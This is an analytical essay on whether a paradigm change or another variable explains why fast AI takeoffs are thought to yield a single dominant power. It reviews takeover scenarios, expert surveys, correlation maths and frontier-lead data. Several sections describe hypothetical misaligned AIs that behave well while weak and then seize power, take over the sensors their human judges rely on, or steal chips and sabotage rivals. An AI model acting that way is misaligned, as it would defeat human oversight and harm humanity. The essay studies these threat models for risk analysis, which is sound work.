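# Does one variable other than a change of paradigm explain both how fast AI takes off and how concentrated its power becomes?

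## Takeoff speed, polarity and the paradigm-change explanation

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. No one has seen a complete takeoff, but people who study the long-run risks of AI have argued for decades about what one would look like, especially how long it would last and how many actors would hold decisive AI power at the end. The AI takeover scenarios they discuss most, about seven of them, tend to pair a fast takeoff with one dominant AI and a slow takeoff with many. One explanation is that a sudden change in the kind of algorithm developers use would produce both a fast takeoff and a single winner.

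### Two meanings of a fast takeoff

A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. Some writers also use "fast" for a jump in AI ability well above the trend of past progress.

A jump and a short takeoff often come together, but they don't have to. Suppose a new algorithm gave developers five years' worth of progress at the old pace in one month, and progress then returned to that pace with AI still near human level. That would be a jump without a short takeoff. Tom Davidson's Compute-Centric Framework report forecasts a short takeoff without a jump. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the report's forecast as "continuous but fast", meaning that AI ability climbs steeply but without a break. Duration is the more useful sense of "fast" for questions about power, because rivals need time to catch up. From here on, "fast"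 on its own means short.

Describing the trend requires four more terms. Compute is the computing power used to develop, train and run AI. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the system. AI systems doing AI research means that AI takes over designing and testing its successors, so that each improvement can speed up the next.

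*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. Together, these have the same effect as increasing training compute more than tenfold a year. A jump above trend has to exceed this already high rate.

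### Who counts as one power

Polarity is the number of actors that hold decisive AI power. A unipolar outcome has one such actor and a multipolar outcome has several. The number depends on whether one counts AI systems, companies or states. If three companies in the same country each build a superintelligent system, and the country's government can give orders to all three companies, the outcome is multipolar to someone counting systems or companies but unipolar to someone counting states. Someone worried about AI escaping human control has reason to count systems, while someone worried about one country dominating the rest has reason to count states. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts surviving AGI actors, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with the broad competence of a human.

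The link between a takeoff and a unipolar outcome is usually a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, applies the term to an AI that "could unilaterally crush or co-opt all competition, should it choose to". Such an advantage makes lasting unipolar rule possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the AI might choose to secure every data centre on Earth against rivals and then delete itself, or to hand its power to some person or institution.

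### A new algorithm that needs very little

Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might work in machines. His post, published in June 2025 with an addition in July 2026, gives the explanation that any alternative must improve on. That explanation starts with a paradigm change, meaning the arrival of a kind of AI algorithm that differs from today's language models and is far more capable for its cost.

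Large language models (LLMs) get most of their ability from learning to predict human text. Byrnes expects them never to reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. Instead, he expects "brain-like AGI", an algorithm that learns by the same principles as the human brain. He doesn't defend his claim about LLMs in the post, and he allows that he could be wrong. Readers who think LLMs will reach superintelligence can reject his argument at this premise.

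Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain. He takes the cortex to be one fairly uniform learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units. The design has to fit in a rather small genome, and evolution had little time to alter it between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" yet to be found. To the objection that someone would have found it already, he concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years and then arrive in a sudden breakthrough, but he names a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

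The brain proves that some algorithm can do these things, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. One commenter on the post pointed out that evolution searches by small local steps, so it must have built the brain from many innovations, perhaps 20, that were each useful alone, and researchers might have to find them one at a time. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the pieces would do nothing LLMs can't already do, so nobody would find it impressive. He said his claims about speed cover only the period after somebody does.

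Byrnes also guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that a single consumer gaming chip could run a human-level system at human speed, and could even train one from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for LLMs in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in that year, with about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his figure comes to roughly 2 × 10²². Someone in the comments on his post priced 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000, and at that rate the whole training run would cost around $13,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that efficiency triples each year, which makes a thousandfold saving worth a little over six years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Byrnes also expects the system to be much more capable. He presents the compute figure as a guess, but if he is right, this is an enormous jump above trend.

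### Thirty person-years or fewer

Even with cheap training, takeoff would be slow if the research took a long time. Byrnes thinks most of the research happens early, while the new approach is still obscure. Once the approach is clearly relevant to AGI, meaning that it does intellectual work LLMs can't and many people believe in it, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0–30 more person-years. Thirty person-years is fifteen researchers working for two years. He compares this with *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario in which LLMs scale to superintelligence and, by his account, the same stage takes millions of person-years.

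Byrnes's main reason is the simple core, but he also points to how the two kinds of AI learn. LLMs reach something like human ability quickly because they imitate humans, but it is then unclear how to take them much further. A brain-like system has to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, which learnt Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it strongly superhuman afterwards takes little extra work. A human-level system could also be improved a lot by adding neurons, running it faster, or having copies pool what they have learnt. If researchers did get stuck, they could draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers. These are an overhang, which is a stock of unused compute or of known but unused methods that allows a sudden gain once someone uses it.

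Byrnes also challenges people who expect a smoother path to name a bottleneck that would let the new paradigm do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. One possible answer is that AI improves through a long tail of small algorithmic gains, as LLMs are widely thought to have done. In a July 2026 addition, Byrnes calls this account of LLMs somewhat misleading. To the extent that it's true, he attributes it to LLMs' dependence on data and compute, which he says brain-like AGI wouldn't share.

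Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, took up the challenge in the comments on the post and proposed efficiency as the bottleneck. The first workable version of a new paradigm might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain, and closing that gap would take a while. He expects developers to run weaker versions on very large clusters in the meantime, possibly in combination with LLMs. In his view, somebody would have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also interprets AlphaZero differently. He estimates that such a system needs roughly 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play, and game-playing programs historically took many years to get through the human range in chess and Go.

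Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team, with less than the equivalent of 32 high-end data-centre chips, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. That claim is much narrower than the one Byrnes makes, so the 3% isn't Greenblatt's estimate for the whole argument. He puts the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before extremely capable superintelligence.

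If a half-finished brain-like system were useful, large companies would invest heavily early on and the new paradigm would arrive gradually. Takeoff would then be slower, and the leaders would be a few projects with huge clusters. So a paradigm change doesn't determine the speed of takeoff unless the new algorithm is also nearly worthless until it is nearly finished. Byrnes gives reasons to expect this, but they rest on an analogy with brains and game-playing programs, and Greenblatt's interpretation of the same programs seems at least as natural.

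### From a short takeoff to a single winner

If so little work is needed, the takeoff is short. Byrnes estimates zero to two years between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence. At the low end, one training run passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. He expects a run from random starting weights to adult human level to take a couple of weeks, since machines can learn at least a hundred times faster than a child. He starts counting before AI reaches human level, so the takeoff itself would be shorter than his estimate. Near the top of his range, it might still last more than a year, which is slow by duration, though still a huge jump above trend.

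None of this depends on AI systems doing AI research. Byrnes explains why with a qualitative formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, human or machine, that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs generally assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that effort rises even faster because AI joins in the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has the right kind of algorithm, so a small team's ordinary effort is enough for a fast takeoff. AI that was excellent at AI research would shorten the takeoff further, but he thinks the critical part will already be over by the time such AI exists.

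Byrnes connects speed to polarity through the idea of "free energy", which he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky by way of Paul Christiano. Free energy consists of the remaining opportunities to gain power, such as profitable trades nobody has made, chips nobody has hacked or secured, and people nobody has manipulated or put on their guard. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AI systems would use up these opportunities first and leave little for a dangerous system. Byrnes doesn't think there would be time. Even five years of mediocre AGIs all over the world wouldn't help, in his view, because a far smarter system would find opportunities they had missed. He also expects developers to reach superintelligence before they have deployed the new AI anywhere, so it would appear in a world much like the present one. The first such system would then have a decisive strategic advantage.

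In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that its competent behaviour would come from reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward signal) rather than from imitating human text, so he expects its goals to be alien to us. This affects how bad a single winner would be but has little bearing on whether there is only one.

### Tens of thousands of possible builders

Cheap training helps to make this takeoff short, and it also lets almost anyone take part. Byrnes writes that once the new paradigm is developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world could probably train a superintelligence from scratch. He contrasts this with the usual picture of about five giant firms, and uses it to argue that regulators would gain little from knowing where the big data centres are. It matters just as much for polarity, because if a training run costs about as much as a used car, one would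 expect a great many powers, whether one counts projects or states.

Byrnes replies that the others come too late. He expects a takeoff so sharp that the first superintelligence finds nearly all the free energy unclaimed and has a first-mover advantage, because power brings more power. An AI that steals some chips is better able to steal more, and it can also use them to improve itself or sabotage its competitors. Dividing the takeoff into three or five stages doesn't change his mind, because he thinks at least one stage would unlock enough power to crush everything that came before. He doesn't think a ban on closed-source AI would help either.

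This works only if the first system secures its position before a second one exists, and some of his assumptions make that doubtful. He thinks the new paradigm will most likely be found by researchers who play with toy models and post their results publicly. Many groups would then have nearly the same ingredients at the same time. With at most thirty person-years of work left, the runner-up might be only weeks behind. That lead could be enough if one training run takes the leader all the way to superintelligence, but it could easily be too short if getting there takes most of two years.

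The new algorithm therefore has two opposite effects on polarity. Cheap training raises the number of projects that could build a superintelligence, while a short takeoff lowers the number of AI systems that can compete with the first. One AI becomes dominant only if the short takeoff outweighs the cheap training, and in that case the speed of the takeoff has removed its rivals. A paradigm change that made training just as cheap but led to a slower takeoff could leave the world with thousands of powers.

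### Four other candidates

Byrnes still holds this view in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he plans for brain-like AGI and doesn't expect an attempt to pause AI development to succeed. He may be right, but his explanation is hard to check because it depends on an algorithm that nobody is known to have built and that he guesses is 5 to 25 years away.

Existing trends could also produce very rapid progress without a new paradigm, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The number of AI systems that developers can run grows about 25-fold a year, because running them becomes ten times as efficient and the compute available for it grows 2.5-fold. If that continues once AI does as much research as humans do, total research effort will rise sharply. Yet the paper treats the concentration of power as a separate problem, which governments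 could reduce in advance by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. On that view, takeoff could be fast without a new algorithm, and polarity could depend on something other than speed.

Four variables other than a change of paradigm can already be observed, and each could plausibly affect both how fast AI takes off and how many powers are left at the end. Openness is how freely methods, code and model weights pass between AI developers. Hardware supply is how many chips there are and who can get them. State involvement is how far states fund AI projects, direct them or take them over. Compute governance is the rules and agreements that limit, track or allocate AI chips and data centres.

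## Measuring how closely speed and polarity go together

Before asking why fast takeoffs tend to have one winner and slow ones several, we should check how strong that tendency is. Speed and polarity could go together in the stories people write about AI, in what experts believe, or in the world. So far, we have evidence only about the stories and beliefs.

### Seven takeover stories

The seven scenarios behind the usual pairing of speed and polarity were all in circulation by September 2021. In each one, AI systems whose goals humans wouldn't endorse end up making the most important decisions about the future. Here, a scenario counts as fast if AI ability both jumps far above trend and does so within a very short period. Polarity is measured by counting AI systems rather than companies or states.

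Two of the seven scenarios are fast. In brain-in-a-box, familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over. In Flash Economy, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, a breakthrough makes several systems superintelligent within months, and they divide up the Earth to avoid conflict while their factories use up the resources humans need.

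The other five scenarios are slow, and Paul Christiano wrote three of them. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", many AI systems gradually take over running society and pursue easily measured targets, such as fewer reported crimes, until humans have lost most of their control. In part 2, the systems learn during training to seek influence, behave well while they are weak, and seize power during a crisis such as a war. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", people train AI systems to make the world look good to human judges, and the systems eventually take control of the sensors those judges rely on. Critch's Production Web is a slower version of Flash Economy, in which companies' AI systems link up into an economy that maximises output at humanity's expense. These four scenarios end with many AIs in power. In Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario, the last of the five, one of many AIs buys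 more hardware and improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage.

| | One AI | Several AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 1 | 4 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no variables go together. Call the top row of the table *a* and *b*, and the bottom row *c* and *d*. Then:

φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Phi would be 1 if every fast scenario had one winner and every slow scenario had several, 0 if speed and polarity were unrelated, and −1 if the pairing were completely reversed. For the seven scenarios it is (4 − 1) ÷ √(2 × 5 × 2 × 5), or 0.30, a fairly weak association.

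In brain-in-a-box, the AI either faithfully pursues a badly chosen training objective or acquires an arbitrary goal by accident. If these two versions count as separate scenarios, *a* becomes 2 and phi rises to 7 ÷ 15, or 0.47. But someone who splits that scenario should also consider merging others. Part 1 of "What failure looks like", "Another (outer) alignment failure story" and Production Web differ mainly in how far the AIs' training objectives are from what people want. If these three count as one scenario and brain-in-a-box isn't split, phi falls to 0.17. Kokotajlo's scenario is also hard to code, because its final stage looks a lot like brain-in-a-box. Coding it as fast for that reason would raise phi from 0.30 to 0.73.

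None of these numbers supports a statistical inference. Suppose someone wrote "one AI" on two cards and "several AIs" on five, then dealt the cards at random to the seven stories. At least one of the two fast stories would get a "one AI" card 11 times out of 21, so chance would produce a correlation this strong (a phi of 0.30 or higher) slightly more than half the time. With eight stories, chance would produce a phi of 0.47 or higher two times in seven.

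Even the card test overstates the evidence for a link, because it treats the stories as independent. Authors wrote several of them to contrast with earlier stories. Christiano offered his as alternatives to the sudden arrival of one superintelligence, and Critch's two scenarios are a fast and a slow version of much the same disaster. Writing three more slow, multipolar stories would change phi without teaching us anything about AI.

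### Only the takeovers

Another problem is that all seven scenarios end in takeover. In a slow takeover, people keep deploying dangerous AI for years despite growing warning signs, and writers usually explain this by competition between companies or states. That competition also makes it likely that there are several powerful AIs. Fast takeovers don't need this explanation, because nobody has time to react. A slow takeoff led by one project with no close rival may be unusually likely to end well, since the project could stop and fix its mistakes. If so, that combination would be missing from any list of takeovers.

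In an invented example, 100 possible takeoffs are split evenly, with 25 in each cell of the table, so speed and polarity are unrelated. AI takes over in 15 of the 25 in every cell except the slow, unipolar one, where it takes over in only 5. Among the 50 takeovers, phi is 0.25. Leaving out the takeoffs that went well has produced a correlation almost as strong as the one in the seven stories.

This matters less for describing what takeovers look like, but a sample of disasters is poor evidence of whether speed affects polarity in general.

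### What the exceptions assume

Two stories break the pattern, one in each direction, and each depends on a choice that the other stories don't require. In Flash Economy, someone must quickly leak or share the breakthrough, perhaps by publishing it or passing it between particular companies. Otherwise the first group to have it could keep it and take over alone. The jump is faster than anything before it, but slow enough for several systems to acquire the new abilities. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a government or research group must centralise the research effort and build a strong lead, probably because it is racing for military or economic dominance.

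The four slow, multipolar stories rely on choices too. People decide to develop advanced AI, automate much of society with it, and respond inadequately when things go wrong, but none of these choices is about who has access to the technology. Brain-in-a-box needs someone to develop the AI and then release it or let it escape.

Needing an extra assumption doesn't make the exceptions less plausible, because the usual scenarios need one too. Brain-in-a-box depends on nobody sharing the decisive method in time, and the slow, multipolar stories depend on no government or company centralising the research. These assumptions are easy to overlook if one already expects fast takeoffs to be unipolar and slow ones to be multipolar.

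Changing other assumptions produces more stories, including a second slow, unipolar one. In it, an AI barely more capable than its rivals takes control of everything else using a single very effective trick, such as exceptional skill at manipulation or cyberattacks. This weakens the idea that a slow takeoff needs an enormous, centralised research effort to end with one winner. Three other variants are slow and multipolar: a series of worsening disasters, a war between automated armies, and a Production Web whose AIs defraud and then attack each other. Adding all four to the original seven gives a phi of 0.24.

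### Five scenarios built for policymakers

A newer study from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, deals with concentration more directly. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) placed five possible futures on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced AI is. They warn that neither axis is precisely defined and that the placements are approximate. The think tank's web version of the study, *The future of AI*, gives definitions clear enough for a rough coding. Progress is fast if AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if it levels off into narrower systems. Development is centralised if one actor dominates and decentralised if several compete.

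The storylines fit these definitions unevenly:

| Scenario | Speed | Who develops the leading AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Many developers, including open-source ones |
| Big AI | Gradual | About five American companies |
| Diplomacy | Fast, until a serious incident | Several companies, with governments cooperating |
| Arms Race | Fast | Rival American and Chinese projects |
| Takeoff | Fast | Depends on the ending |

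Takeoff is the best candidate for a fast scenario with one dominant developer. If it counts as unipolar and the other four as multipolar, phi is 0.41. Big AI is hard to classify, though. Its five firms count as several actors, but in one ending they are rumoured to have quietly divided up the global market and shut out newcomers. Counting states instead of firms also puts one country far ahead, with Chinese firms more than a year behind. If Big AI counts as unipolar along with Takeoff, phi becomes −0.17, so the sign depends on one debatable classification.

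The scenarios are also better suited to comparing rates of progress than lengths of takeoff. They assume that compute for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Takeoff. In Plateau, AI remains useful but limited, and in Big AI, agents still need human oversight. A gradual future on this chart may therefore contain no takeoff, rather than one that lasts years.

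The way the team built the scenarios also affects which combinations appear. The Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 possible influences on AI to nine yes-or-no parameters, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. These allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten narratives, and gave no probabilities.

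Two of the team's choices bear directly on speed and polarity. Its nine parameters included whether one developer had a lead of at least a year, but not whether a leading developer went from automating half of AI research to superintelligence in under a month. So the team never systematically combined a clear leader with both sudden and slower takeoffs. It also ruled out any US–China arms race in which AI hadn't automated AI research, because it assumed governments wouldn't treat AI as a top security priority without rapid gains. That assumption may be right, but it excludes slow futures with heavy state involvement from the start.

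After the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive models with public weights, the team also added an ending to Takeoff with a more distributed group of developers. The new ending kept the takeoff fast but changed the polarity, which suggests that the team doesn't regard a single winner as necessary for a fast takeoff.

### What experts believe

Expert surveys could improve on counting stories, because experts can say how likely each possibility is. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports 75 responses from researchers who work on AI safety and governance, a response rate of 56%. Assuming AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, respondents gave an average probability of 16% to a superintelligence scenario of the brain-in-a-box kind, 18% to part 1 of "What failure looks like", and 16% to part 2. They gave 26% to war and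 misuse combined, and about 25% to "other". Researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were unsure of their own estimates.

All three named takeover scenarios fit the expected pattern. One is fast and unipolar, and the other two are slow and multipolar. Calculating phi from the respondents' probabilities for these scenarios alone, instead of from counts, gives exactly 1, because none of them is fast and multipolar or slow and unipolar. Respondents could assign a probability to Flash Economy or Kokotajlo's scenario only under "other".

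Some of the written descriptions under "other" were variations on the three named scenarios, but others could have been exceptions. If the whole 25% were exceptions, split evenly between fast, multipolar takeovers and slow, unipolar ones, phi would be about 0.29. That is the lowest value compatible with the averages, provided everything under "other" was an AI takeover that fits in the table. Experts may well believe in a much stronger correlation, but the survey can't establish that.

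Asking about speed and polarity separately would be better. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) came closest to doing this in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions with 47 possible conditions in total, and collected 79 responses about how likely the conditions were and 42 about how large their impact would be. They recruited widely, from leading AI companies to online forums, so respondents' expertise ranged from basic knowledge to active work in the field.

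The questionnaire, headed *Instructions*, asks separately about takeoff speed and how widely developers and users share advanced AI. The speed options are fast (hours to weeks), two moderate ones (months to years), and slow (decades). A takeoff of a few months would therefore count as moderate, though it is fast by the usual definition. The distribution options are widely shared AI, several leading companies keeping pace with each other, and one organisation with a significant lead.

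On average, respondents gave a fast takeoff a likelihood of 45%, each of the moderate takeoffs 55% and a slow one 33%. They gave centralised development 38%, multipolar development 66% and decentralised development 49%. The likelihoods for each question add up to well over 100% because Kilian and colleagues, who were building scenarios rather than forecasting, told respondents to rate each condition independently.

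These averages don't show whether the respondents expected a fast takeoff to be centralised. Even if one treats the 45% and 38% as ordinary probabilities, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 38%, and phi could be anywhere from −0.71 to 0.87. To narrow that range, someone would have to ask how likely centralised development is if takeoff is fast and if it is slow, and the questionnaire includes neither question.

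Kilian and colleagues afterwards calculated correlations between the ratings, drew a network linking the strongly correlated conditions, and used an algorithm to find groups within it. The algorithm found two groups, one containing fast takeoff and centralised development and the other containing the slower and more distributed outcomes. At first sight, this fits the takeover stories.

The two groups also differ in their AI paradigms, in a way that doesn't fit Byrnes's explanation. The group with fast takeoff and centralised development contains the current paradigm and a compute overhang, while the group with multipolar and decentralised development contains the new paradigm. Kilian and colleagues then constructed four scenarios. One combines the current paradigm with a fast, centralised takeoff after unused computing power suddenly becomes available, and another combines a new paradigm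 with slow, decentralised progress.

Fast takeoff and centralised development may have been grouped together because respondents found both alarming, whether or not they expected them to happen together. The correlations drew on impact ratings as well as likelihoods, and the two groups look very much like a list of dangerous conditions and a list of reassuring ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents rated the impact of fast takeoff at 0.88 on average, an AI arms race at 0.86, the current paradigm at 0.76 and centralised development at 0.75. In the other group, a new paradigm averaged 0.34, decentralised development 0.40 and strong international governance 0.15. Almost every condition in the first group has a higher impact rating than almost every condition in the second. The grouping may therefore be only weak evidence against the view that a new paradigm makes takeoff both fast and unipolar.

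Surveying more people wouldn't solve this unless the questions also changed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 AI risks. The experts rated how likely and severe the harms were, who was vulnerable and who was responsible. Those ratings don't measure the link between takeoff speed and polarity.

### From stories to the world

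Even a perfect survey would measure only beliefs. Respondents have often read the same scenarios, and some write new ones, so agreement between surveys and scenarios is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. An expert who learnt about takeoff from *Superintelligence* might associate speed with a single winner without having thought much about the alternatives.

The stories don't represent the world well either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes scenario work as constructing several plausible futures rather than predicting precisely. It also reports sceptics' complaint that a chain of individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. A simple count gives an implausible story as much weight as one that most experts expect.

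The correlation between speed and polarity among stories is positive under most codings, but it is weak and fragile. The correlation among experts' beliefs may be stronger, but nobody has measured it properly. Neither is much evidence of how often fast takeoffs would end with a single power. The case for a real-world correlation has to rest on arguments about what makes takeoffs fast or slow and what lets one actor pull ahead.

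## Testing whether one variable causes both

Suppose fast takeoffs would end with a single power more often than slow ones. Speed itself might be the reason, or another variable might tend to make takeoffs both fast and unipolar. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle for such cases in *The Direction of Time* (1956). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) presents it, when two events happen together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or both have a common cause.

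### Common causes and screening off

In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe sometimes fall ill on the same night because they eat together and occasionally share bad food. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights. Overall, each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but they are both ill on 7.3%.

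On nights with bad food, each actor is ill 80% of the time and both are ill 64% of the time, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8. Learning that the leading man is ill therefore doesn't change the probability that the leading lady is. The same is true on nights with good food, when both are ill 1% of the time. The correlation between two effects disappears once their common cause is fixed, which Reichenbach called screening off.

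To apply this to takeoffs, we can divide possible futures into those with a paradigm change and those without. If paradigm change fully explains any link between takeoff speed and concentration of power, then within each group, fast takeoffs should be no more likely than slow ones to be unipolar.

A single exception can't settle whether paradigm change is a common cause. When both actors are ill, there is about an 88% chance that the food was bad, so it was fine on roughly one such night in eight. Likewise, paradigm change could still be a common cause if a takeoff were fast and unipolar without a paradigm change, or fast with several winners, as in Flash Economy. The principle concerns how often things happen together, and individual stories only show which combinations are conceivable.

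The cause must also be something that might or might not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that something present in every case can't produce a correlation. For example, every AI takeoff would need computers, so the existence of computers can't explain why fast takeoffs are more often unipolar.

### How much correlation one cause can produce

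If a cause is either present or absent, a short formula gives the size of the correlation between speed and polarity. The cause is present with probability *p*. Without it, the chance of a fast takeoff is *f* and the chance of a unipolar outcome is *u*. With it, these chances become *f + a* and *u + b*, so *a* and *b* are the cause's effects on speed and polarity. The formula holds if speed and polarity are independent once the cause is fixed.

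The covariance measures how much more often fast and unipolar go together than they would by chance. It is P(fast and unipolar) − P(fast) × P(unipolar), and the two parts are:

P(fast and unipolar) = p(f + a)(u + b) + (1 − p)fu = fu + p(au + bf + ab)

P(fast) × P(unipolar) = (f + pa)(u + pb) = fu + p(au + bf) + p²ab

Almost everything cancels when one subtracts the second line from the first:

**covariance = p(1 − p) × a × b**

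The troupe example confirms this. Bad food has a probability of 0.1 and raises each actor's chance of illness by 0.7. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 gives 0.0441, or 4.41%, which is the difference between 7.3% and 2.89%.

Phi, the measure of correlation used for the takeover stories, is the covariance divided by √[P(fast) × P(slow) × P(unipolar) × P(multipolar)]. It is 0.31 for the two actors and 0.30 for the seven stories. So even a correlation that weak requires a strong cause, which in the actors' case makes each of them eight times as likely to fall ill.

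The next table assumes that the cause is present in half of all futures, that half of all takeoffs are fast, and that half are unipolar. An effect of +0.6 on speed then means 80% of takeoffs are fast with the cause and 20% without it. These numbers are illustrative.

| Effect on the chance of a fast takeoff | Effect on the chance of a unipolar outcome | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.36 |
| +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
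| +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.36 |
| +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

The effects multiply, so halving both cuts phi to a quarter. A variable that greatly speeds up takeoff but doesn't affect polarity explains none of the correlation, and one that speeds up takeoff but spreads power more widely lowers it.

Paradigm change is a good test case. If Byrnes is right, its effect on speed would be large, say +0.6. Its effect on polarity is harder to guess, because cheap training and a short takeoff push polarity in opposite directions. If they nearly cancel and leave a net effect of +0.2, phi is only 0.12. If cheap training has the stronger effect and the net is −0.2, phi is −0.12.

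The correlation also depends on the probability *p* of a paradigm change, since p(1 − p) is largest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Byrnes expects that superintelligence will need a new algorithm. For someone 95% sure of this, a paradigm change happens in nearly every future that contains a takeoff, so it can explain little of the difference between fast and slow takeoffs. Even with effects of +0.6 on both speed and polarity, phi would be about 0.10. A paradigm change explains the correlation better if one is quite unsure whether it will happen.

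A deeper problem with this trial is that the formula holds only if speed and polarity are independent once the paradigm is fixed. In Byrnes's account they aren't. He expects a single winner because the takeoff is too short for anyone to catch up, so speed affects polarity, and it could do so even if the two had no common cause.

### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Whether the leading project can shut out its rivals depends on its lead time, meaning how far ahead it is of the next project in weeks or months. If takeoff takes a year, a project with a four-month lead still has eight months to go when the runner-up starts its own takeoff. If takeoff takes two weeks, a project with the same lead finishes before the runner-up starts.

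If AI ability doubles ten times during a takeoff, at a steady pace, and the runner-up follows the same path four months later, then the gap in ability when the leader finishes depends only on how quickly the projects move. At the end of a five-year takeoff, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as the runner-up. At the end of a one-year takeoff it is 10 times as capable, and at the end of a two-week takeoff about 1,000 times.

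Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, makes much the same argument. It argues that, other things equal, the first AGI project would be more powerful relative to the rest of the world if progress is faster, if rapid progress continues for longer, and if the project depends less on outsiders. With enough of all three, the project could become a de facto world government. Speed alone may not be enough. If a takeoff lasted two weeks and then stalled slightly above human level, rivals might be able to resist most of what the leader could do until they caught up.

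The leading language model is now usually overtaken within a few months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to about June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

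Seven weeks probably underestimates how far ahead the leading company is, because many of these models lost first place to a newer model from the same company. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the leading model changed six times between OpenAI's GPT-5 taking the lead in August 2025 and mid-June 2026, but the leading company changed only twice. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went ahead on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took the lead back 23 days later.

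A better measure is how long another company took to match each leader's score. Going by the same table, this took about 15 weeks for GPT-5, three weeks for Gemini 3 Pro, eight weeks for GPT-5.2 Pro and 12 weeks for GPT-5.4 Pro. These figures are still rough. They cover only released models, and a company that kept its best system private could be further ahead than the table suggests.

The scores are also too uncertain to tell with confidence which company was ahead in June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide. Epoch AI finds that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a gap of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress.

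Leads look longer when measured between countries. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The next table compares three leads with takeoffs of different lengths. The four-month lead is also Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026.

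| Lead | Two-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 3.5 times as long | 13% | 3% |
| Four months | 8.7 times as long | 33% | 7% |
| Seven months | 15 times as long | 58% | 12% |

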